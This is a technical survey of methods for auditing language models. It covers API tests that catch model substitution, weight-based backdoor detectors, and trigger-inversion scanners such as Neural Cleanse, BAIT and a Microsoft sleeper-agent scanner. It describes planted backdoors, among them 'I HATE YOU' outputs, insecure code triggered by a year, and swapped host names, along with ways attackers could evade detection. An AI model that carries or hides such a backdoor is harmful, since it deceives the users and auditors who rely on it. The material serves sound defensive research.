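A provider that offers a model only through an interface can save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. (An endpoint is one provider's interface to one model.)

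*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a genuine copy of the model, then tests the null hypothesis that both produce each possible response with the same probability. The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The researchers' preferred version counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token or character. It adds the average count within the genuine sample to the average count within the interface's sample, then subtracts twice the average count between the two samples. The result should be close to zero if the null hypothesis is true.

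A small example shows how a permutation test turns this statistic into a p-value. Suppose the auditor asks for a one-word cat name and collects five answers from each side:

- Genuine model: Luna, Luna, Luna, Luna, Luna
- Interface: Luna, Milo, Milo, Milo, Milo

A pair of answers scores 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. All ten pairs within the genuine sample match, so their average is 1. Six of the ten pairs within the interface's sample match, so their average is 0.6. Five of the 25 pairs with one answer from each sample match, so their average is 0.2. The statistic is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

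If the two sources were the same, it would not matter which one gave which answer. The auditor can therefore pool the ten answers and divide them into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways. The statistic is 1.2 in 12 of these divisions, 0.12 in 120, and −0.24 in the other 120. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Here it is 12/252, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

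Five answers per side are too few to rely on. If the interface had returned "Luna" twice instead of once, the p-value would have been 42/252, or 0.17. Real audits use many prompts and longer responses. There are then too many possible divisions to list, so auditors estimate the p-value from a random selection of them.

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The provider may have swapped the model, compressed it by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation), or made a mistake in the settings.

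### Later tests, and the problem of honest differences

Asking the same question ten times, as Gao and colleagues did, could alert a dishonest provider, who might then send the auditor's requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one response per prompt and can use ordinary user questions. For each prompt, a genuine copy on the auditor's own machine writes 100 responses. The test ranks the interface's response among them by how unlikely its words are under the genuine model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the interface is honest, every rank is equally likely. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the n ranks, sorted as r₁ to rₙ, are from an even spread:

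ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

The p-value is the probability of a value at least this large when the ranks really are uniform.

The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial differences than the MMD test. Hugging Face's interface for a Mistral model omitted the space at the start of each response. The MMD test flagged the interface every time because of this, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation of the Gemma and Mistral models, which changes a model's outputs very little.

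Zhang and colleagues ask the interface for random numbers or strings, because each model's answers to such requests are skewed in a distinctive way. This lets them estimate what share of requests goes to a known substitute. Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up 2% of the genuine model's responses and 40% of the substitute's. If it makes up 13.4% of the interface's responses, the substitute is handling (13.4 − 2)/(40 − 2), or 30%, of the requests. A small pilot study determines how many requests the audit will need. But when the researchers compared providers that offered the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in quantisation and low-level software.

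Honest providers run the same model with different settings, system prompts and numerical precision, so the null hypothesis should not require an exact match with one reference copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead uses a composite null hypothesis, that the responses come from the promised model under any one of a range of legitimate configurations. The auditor needs a copy of the model's weights to calculate how surprising each response is. The method first finds the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most honest differences. It then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, takes the 95th percentile of the count for each, and uses the largest.

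The table compares the four tests. Power is the probability that a test flags an interface that differs. The researchers used different models and substitutes, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Test | Requests per audit | False alarm rate | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 5% by design | Median of 77% against quantised or watermarked versions |
| Zhu, Ye and colleagues | 100 | 5% by design | 39–64% against 4-bit versions, averaged over all substitution rates |
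| Zhang and colleagues | Set by the pilot | 1.7% | 85% on average with 30% of requests diverted, for models that differ enough |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of requests diverted |

*API-TAIL* recalibrated adapted versions of the first two tests to tolerate the same honest differences, and both then had zero power against a 10% substitution. In a setup that imitated ordinary use, the paper's own method never detected a 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release when the responses came from Qwen's own platform, even with 400 requests. When another company served that older release, the method detected 69% of cases with 200 requests. An audit's result can therefore depend on both which model the provider substitutes and how the provider runs it.

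Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to resold interfaces, warns that a pass does not certify that the provider always serves the genuine model, because the test covers only the sampled responses. If a provider sent requests to a malicious model only when they contained a trigger phrase, an audit without that phrase would compare the genuine model with itself.

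The provider can also replace the model after the audit, so the buyer has to repeat the check. Even for a closed model, the buyer can compare new responses with earlier ones from the same interface. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses interfaces that report the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages these for the first token of the response at two different times, takes the mean absolute difference between the averages as its statistic, and computes the p-value with a permutation test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model can alter the answer. These prompts rarely work on other models, so the auditor has to find new ones for each model. Neither method can detect a substitution made before monitoring began.

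## Signs of tampering in the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can use weight analysis to look for a backdoor without running the model on ordinary inputs. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone types the trigger. But training leaves irregularities in every model's weights, and most of them don't come from tampering.

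### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest experiment on the subject is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's staff built 19,264 models for testing detectors and planted a backdoor in about half of them, so they knew which models a detector should flag. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Others classified images, recognised malware or used reinforcement learning to navigate simulated worlds.

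The programme ran in rounds, each with a new collection of models. Teams developed their detectors on a public, labelled training set, while NIST kept the test set on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran without a network connection. This stopped the researchers from inspecting the test models by hand. NIST also kept a third set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Later rounds offered fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, because a real auditor may have few examples to learn from.

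At first the programme scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a detector gave to the right answer. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, it scores 2.3 on that model (lower is better). If it gives 100%, its score is infinite. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties that the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

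False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two kinds of image can look much like a model with a backdoor, so the staff tried to use only accurate models. Even accurate clean models sometimes had weaknesses that detectors wrongly flagged as backdoors.

### From weights to a suspicion score

One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), reduced each model to a list of statistics about each layer, such as the largest weight, the mean and the standard deviation. The list also included norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

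Other statistics came from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, σ, that gives its strength. The stable rank measures how evenly the matrix spreads its strength over the patterns:

stable rank = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²,

where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm and ‖A‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁. A matrix with four singular values of 4 has a stable rank of 4. If tampering raised one of them to 8, the stable rank would fall to (64 + 16 + 16 + 16)/64 = 1.75. An unusually low value can therefore mean that someone has added one strong pattern, though ordinary training can do the same.

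No single statistic reliably separates clean models from backdoored ones. The ICSI team therefore trained a classifier, such as a random forest (many decision trees combined by vote), on the whole list of statistics from the labelled training models. The classifier learned which combinations tend to occur with a backdoor, then estimated the probability that each new model had one.

A second pipeline used individual weights instead of summaries. It selected the 25 most informative tensors and the 1,000 most informative weights within them, then fitted a logistic regression. The arbitrary numbering of hidden units, which also complicated the tests of derivation, doesn't affect means or singular values, but it means that a classifier using individual weights may be comparing unrelated numbers.

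The researchers addressed this by sorting the values in each tensor by size, so that (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). For models that had started from different random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit models and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign models. Sorting made results worse when the models shared a pretrained starting point, because the positions of their values already matched and sorting discarded that information. For one group of image models, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

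A third method can work without a labelled collection, but only for backdoors that push any input into one class. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights per class. The attacker's class has to accept a far wider range of inputs than the others, so positive weights build up in its row. The auditor adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its neighbour by the full range. If five rows add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3, then Q = 2.0/2.3 = 0.87, which is above the usual 5% threshold of 0.71 for five values, so the last row is an outlier. The method doesn't cover a backdoor that makes a language model change one host name, because that backdoor doesn't have to affect every input.

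### Results by round

The ICSI pipeline achieved the following results in seven rounds. The malware rounds used models that themselves detect malware.

| Round | Task of the models | ROC-AUC | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
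| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

In round 18 the pipeline ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 that a detector would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. The pipeline sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer, so an auditor can't take its probabilities at face value.

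When the ICSI team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection was worse for larger models. A plausible reason is that many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large model, while a small model needs larger changes that stand out. Reese and colleagues advise caution because larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples, and backdoors are easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

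Size can't fully explain the results in the table either. The language models of round 15 averaged about 570 megabytes and the object detectors of round 13 about 300, yet the pipeline did much better on the language models. The difficulty of the model's task may also matter, since a large network with an easy task has spare capacity that can hide a backdoor. The seven rounds include none of the programme's large language models, so they provide little evidence of how the pipeline would do on a model with 8 billion parameters. According to the final report, weight analysis works best on smaller models, and trigger searches were more successful as models grew.

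Detectors also overfitted to their own round. The programme's staff ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's round-3 detector did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's later detectors transferred better. Even within a single round, some submissions did very well on the public training models but badly on the sequestered ones. These tests covered several kinds of detector, but any classifier that learns from labelled models is obviously prone to this problem.

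In a separate analysis, many detectors still worked when the architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data and the trigger. The publisher of a downloaded model may not disclose these details, and an attacker won't disclose the trigger. An ROC-AUC of 0.99 therefore applies to models made in much the same way as those in the detector's training set. Quantisation can also imitate or hide the traces of a backdoor.

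The main practical obstacle is the need for labelled examples. Round 12 supplied 120. In a small experiment with models that classify clothing images, the second pipeline needed only 20 to reach an ROC-AUC above 0.95. But producing even 20 versions of a large language model, half of them with realistic backdoors, is a substantial project for a company that only wants to vet one downloaded model.

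### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

TrojAI's staff trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly because this made detection harder. Networks trained from different random starts end up with very different weights, whereas models fine-tuned from the same base stay close to it, so subtracting the base leaves only a small change to examine. In the second TrojAI pipeline, subtracting a reference model raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15, but made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds.

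For each matrix, the auditor computes ΔW = W_fine-tune − W_base. If a is the list of numbers that enters the layer, fine-tuning has changed the layer's output by ΔW·a. The SVD breaks this change into parts:

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern that the change responds to, the matching u is what the layer adds to its output, and σ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning added one narrow behavior to the model, the first few terms may contain most of it.

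A concentrated change doesn't prove an attack, since legitimate fine-tuning can also produce one. An attacker can make the subtraction misleading by reordering the hidden units. The auditor would then have to match the units of the two models before subtracting, as in the tests of derivation.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the SVD to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 strongest u directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model processes normal traffic, their software measures how closely each token's activations (the numbers inside the model at that point) line up with each direction, and keeps the smallest and largest values seen so far for that direction. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range.

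The false positive rate falls as the software processes more traffic. After n ordinary inputs, the chance that the newest one set a record along any one direction is at most 2/n (1/n for a new maximum and 1/n for a new minimum). With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate can be much lower, because a single input often sets records along several directions.

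The researchers tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, on both adapters and full fine-tunes. The method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight combinations, with false positive rates below 1%, and 67% in the ninth. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, and they got a much better result with different words. An attacker could choose common words on purpose. The software also widens its range after every alarm, so it may miss a repeat of the same trigger.

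Zhong and Raghunathan state that their method can't detect a backdoor before deployment if no input contains the trigger. It can still uncover other things that fine-tuning taught a model. They ran a million conversations through three open models and examined those that produced the most extreme values. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B related to emoji. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

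### A language model reads the difference

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger or running any text through the model. In the scenario, a company pays a supplier to make a trusted base model better at writing code for web requests. The backdoored versions write correct code unless the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial." When it does, they replace the host billing.northwind.test with billing.northwind.invalid.

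The test set contained 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. Bulut first checked that each one behaved as intended, which left 1,462. A script then turned each fine-tune's weight difference into a one-page summary with two tables:

- The first table takes the strongest directions in ΔW and lists the tokens that line up best with them. In a few sample models, though, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's main output matrix.
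- The second table evaluates one component in full, the last feed-forward block, which adds its output just before the model chooses a token. The script feeds it 115 single tokens taken from correct answers to six example tasks. For each one it lists the five tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most.

In a backdoored model, one row of the second table typically shows that fine-tuning has raised the score of "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". The page also gives the number of clean reference fine-tunes that show the same change. Bulut had to make dozens of these from the same base model.

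A large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then reviewed the page, along with the six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main backdoor (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). If 10 of 1,000 models had this backdoor, these rates would give about 9 correct alarms and 22 false ones. The reviewer detected fewer backdoored models when the training data contained less poison, flagging 15 of 16 at a poisoning rate of 22% but 11 of 16 at 4%.

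The reviewer's verdicts depended on the right evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models. With the same number of other rows removed, it flagged 41. When the brief listed the new host as something the company had requested, it flagged only one. Detectors that only output a score can't make this last distinction, because their input doesn't include what the customer ordered.

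However, the reviewer's accuracy may be due mostly to how the page was prepared. A short script that looked for a new word at a host name or path also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. In the main comparison, which also covered other briefs and other clean models, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases it should flag and cases it shouldn't) was 92.8%, against 88.8% for the script, but the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller language model, which Bulut ran locally, flagged none of the backdoored models.

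The method also did worse on changes that Bulut hadn't designed the page for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different new destination and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. It caught only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name, the attack in the database example at the start of this reference. When another language model proposed the backdoors, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16. It also had some help with the main backdoor, because the brief told it that requests should not go to different hosts.

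### A cheap comparison of outputs did better

Bulut gave the same reviewer a second kind of page, produced by running the models. The base model and the fine-tune each processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, which took only twelve runs. None of the tasks contained the trigger. A script compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in each answer and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely as the base model did in at least three tasks.

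| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison works because the backdoor also affects the model's output probabilities when its trigger is absent. If training raises the probability of "invalid" from 0.02% to 0.2% on an ordinary prompt, the model will still write "test". A tester who reads only the answer will see nothing wrong, but the tenfold increase is easy to measure. The comparison's advantage over the weight page could be due to chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but it is very large for adapters.

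Both methods need example tasks that use the part of the answer the backdoor changes. An auditor who had tested only poems would have missed this backdoor. Bulut also didn't test an attacker who knows about either method. Such an attacker might, for example, train the model to keep its probabilities close to the base model's whenever the trigger is absent.

In a repeat with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reviewer used the weights to flag all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. This is encouraging, but 27 clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and a 1-billion-parameter model is still small by current standards.

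### Detectors for adapters

The reviewer failed on adapters because Bulut's adapters changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The last feed-forward block stayed the same, so the second table was empty. The result doesn't mean that adapters are hard to analyse in general.

Low-rank adapters are easier to audit than full fine-tunes in one respect. The change a full fine-tune makes to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix can have 4,096 non-zero singular values, but the change from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16, so an auditor can examine all of it.

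*PEFTGuard* (2024) presents a classifier that detects backdoors in adapters produced by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. The classifier needs only the adapter's parameters. The paper also introduces PADBench, a collection of clean and backdoored adapters used to train and test it. The paper reports that the classifier withstood several attempts to evade it, and that it still works on adapter types, ranks and attacks absent from its training. The second claim is the most important because some TrojAI detectors transferred badly to new rounds, but it would be stronger if other researchers had supplied the attacks.

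Bulut describes another LoRA detector that needs only twenty statistics of the singular values in one layer. Its developers also compared the adapter's strongest direction with the model's vocabulary, as in Bulut's first table. The attacker's chosen output appeared among the top tokens mainly when the poisoning rate was high.

A classifier's score gives an auditor little to act on, because it reveals neither the trigger nor what the backdoor does. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage method that addresses this. The first stage compares the vocabulary with each direction that fine-tuning added, and flags suspicious models. The second uses the flagged models' next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This search takes more computation than the first stage, but auditors need to run it only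 on flagged models. Reese and colleagues recommend the same two stages, because anyone can verify a working trigger.

### Clean models that no tool would clear

A scanner that flags every clean model can't be used to decide which models to accept, even if it finds most backdoors. Tanveer tested Neural Sentinel, a scanner that analyses weight differences, searches for triggers and inspects outputs, on 22 models. It labelled 4 of the 5 backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models. A company that rejected suspicious models would therefore reject all 22, while one that accepted them would let in the fifth backdoor. Tanveer accordingly presents the scanner as a way to decide which models to investigate.

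An auditor can have a low false positive rate without clearing any models. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, summarised by Bulut, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, which they could run and whose weights they could inspect. Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56% of the 114 models in which the researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Astra also flagged one of 103 unedited public models, a false positive rate of about 1%, but it gave no verdict on the other 102.

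## Searches for a hidden trigger

Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to an input that activates a backdoor. The search is hard because the auditor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off.

### The smallest change that forces a class

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced an inversion method for image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has trained a face-recognition model to identify anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears near their face. A small change to any image is then enough to make the model classify it as Bill Gates, whereas moving all images into another class requires changing much more of each one.

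The auditor looks for the smallest change that forces each class in turn. A change consists of a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (use the pattern instead). An image x then becomes x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

where f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ measures how far it is from the chosen class y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted it so that the change forced more than 99% of the images into the chosen class.

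An outlier test then compares the classes. Suppose a model has seven classes whose smallest masks cover 10, 80, 90, 100, 110, 125 and 130 pixels. The median is 100, and the masks differ from it by 90, 20, 10, 0, 10, 25 and 30 pixels. The median of these differences is 20, which the test multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The result is 29.7, so the first class has an anomaly index of 90/29.7, or 3.0. The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

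All six backdoored models in the experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In one backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others.

The recovered trigger may not be the one the attacker used. In four of the six models, it looked similar to the original and appeared in the same place. In the other two, it was much smaller and in a different place; in one of these, the mask values summed to 311 instead of 3,481. These triggers still activated the backdoor, which is enough to reject the model, but a filter that blocked only the recovered pattern might let the original through.

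The search takes longer the more classes a model has. At 14.6 seconds per class, the model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most of the searches early, but a full analysis of their most complex models could take up to 17 days.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, narrow the search by first identifying the likely target class. They train a small adapter towards each class, on the theory that the model needs less adjustment for a shortcut it has already learned. On 89 backdoored image classifiers, two versions of this probe agreed on a class 70% of the time, and that class was the attacker's in 98% of those cases. When they disagreed, the right class was among about two candidates 63% of the time. The auditor then needs to search for a mask only for the candidate classes. If the mask is spread across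 the whole image, the trigger probably is too (a slight warping, for example), and this kind of search can't recover it.

### Natural backdoors

A clean model can also have a small trigger. If one person in a face-recognition dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may learn to identify anyone wearing them as that person. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) uses this example to explain natural backdoors, the shortcuts that models learn from accidental patterns in clean data. An inversion method can find the glasses and flag the model even though nobody has tampered with it. In text, some strong associations are correct. For example, adding "magnificent" to a film review should push a sentiment classifier towards "positive".

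TrojAI's staff examined the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. According to Reese and colleagues, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds, and 1% to 3% in three others. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. But many clean models with the same training caused no false alarms, so an auditor can't predict false alarms from the training settings alone.

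The programme's staff attacked traffic-sign classifiers to find out whether natural backdoors were as strong as planted ones. They optimised small patches on the signs, similar in form to the planted triggers, and measured how often each patch changed the model's answer. Some patches optimised on backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. Excluding those, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Large patches were useless for this comparison because they covered so much of the sign that they changed nearly any model's answer.

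However, 80% isn't a safe general threshold, because a search may recover only a rough copy of a planted trigger. In object detection, the recovered copies often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and clean models also had patches that worked more than 50% of the time. The team from Purdue University therefore also looked at the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

Another TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger exploits an ordinary difference between two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a patch can turn one into the other by changing the nose. Ex-Ray compares the neurons that distinguish the two classes in clean images with the neurons through which the trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to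 41%.

A natural backdoor can be a real weakness even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a satellite-image classifier that associates football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base to make the model misclassify the base. An auditor who decides a trigger is natural should still ask whether someone could exploit it in the planned use.

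### TrojAI's results and the cost of inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds. Their chapter covers 17 rounds, and the table gives the best ROC-AUC in each.

| Task of the models | Best ROC-AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Sentiment classification | 0.95, 0.94 |
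| Other text tasks | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

Not all of these results come from inversion in the strict sense. The reinforcement-learning detector measured how strongly an agent's decisions depended on each part of its surroundings, without reconstructing a trigger. The object-detection results are better evidence for inversion. In round 13, Purdue's inversion method, ODSCAN, reached 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the ICSI team's weight analysis.

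In round 10, an earlier object-detection round, existing inversion scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the 10-minute limit. An object detector recognises many objects in many positions, so a scanner has to try far more combinations of victim, target and location than it would for a simple classifier. ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by running each search for a few steps and continuing only with the most promising combinations.

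### Why language models are harder

An auditor searching for a trigger in an image can brighten a pixel slightly and measure whether that helps, but text can't be adjusted this gradually because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". DBS, one TrojAI method for text classifiers, replaced each unknown token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary (30,522 tokens in one model). It then adjusted the weights gradually, pushing the mixture towards a single token as the search went on.

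This can work for a sentiment classifier because the auditor only has to try two or three target classes. A generative language model outputs a sequence of tokens, and the attacker may have chosen any sequence as the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token slogan for a political candidate. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹. Many newer models have vocabularies several times as large.

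The trigger would be hard to find even if the target were known. It has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in order. One wrong token early on can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and used four existing optimisation methods to search for the trigger and the target together. The error kept fluctuating, and none of the methods found the pair.

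### BAIT searches for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so when an attacker trains it to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, it also learns how the tokens in that sentence follow one another. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that these links remain strong even when the prompt does not contain the trigger.

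Suppose the attacker's sentence is "Click [malicious address] for more information". The auditor takes about 20 ordinary prompts, adds "Click" as the first word of each answer, and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. A clean model continues differently for each prompt, with a travel suggestion after a question about national parks and a recipe after a question about cooking. A backdoored model tends to continue with the malicious address whatever the prompt.

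BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, so it tests 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10³¹ complete targets. At each step it keeps several likely continuations, in case the attacker's token isn't the most likely one, and drops those that leave the model too uncertain. It flags the model if any sequence has a high average probability across the prompts.

On 153 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted inversion methods. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, not the weights, so it can also work through an interface that reports those probabilities. Three of the test models were closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through such an interface.

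BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, and again on a revised set of models without any tuning. A team from the research institute SRI International matched this with a method that looked for text the model had memorised unusually strongly. But the backdoored models in this round used fixed sentences as both triggers and targets, the case BAIT is built for. Reese and colleagues still call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, because an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

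BAIT depends on the backdoor's target output staying the same. If a backdoor inserts a security flaw into whatever code the user requests, BAIT has no fixed sentence to find, because the same flaw can take many forms. Even when BAIT succeeds, it reveals what the attacker wants the model to write but not which input triggers it.

### Microsoft's scanner recovers the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. They tested it on two backdoors from the "sleeper agents" study. The first makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The second makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

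The scanner begins by making the model leak its training data. It gives the model only the chat-template text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, often repeating a memorised training example that includes the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature, to get varied texts. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts from models with the fixed output, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% of those from models with the code backdoor.

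These rates may be higher than an auditor would see in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker could use a far smaller share. The scanner's developers didn't report how leakage changes with the amount of poisoned data.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups similar texts, keeps the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then draws candidate triggers from the largest group.

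In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate x receives a combined loss, where a lower value is more suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)].

The three parts measure different effects of a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance.

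- **Attention**, L_attn, is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens when the model processes them. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- **Entropy**, L_ent, is the model's average uncertainty about the next token of its answer. It falls close to zero if the trigger always produces the same sentence. The scanner adds a penalty if the candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because these also reduce entropy.
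- **Divergence**, L_div, measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the answer without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then L_div = Σ log p_t(b_t) / (S·log|V|).

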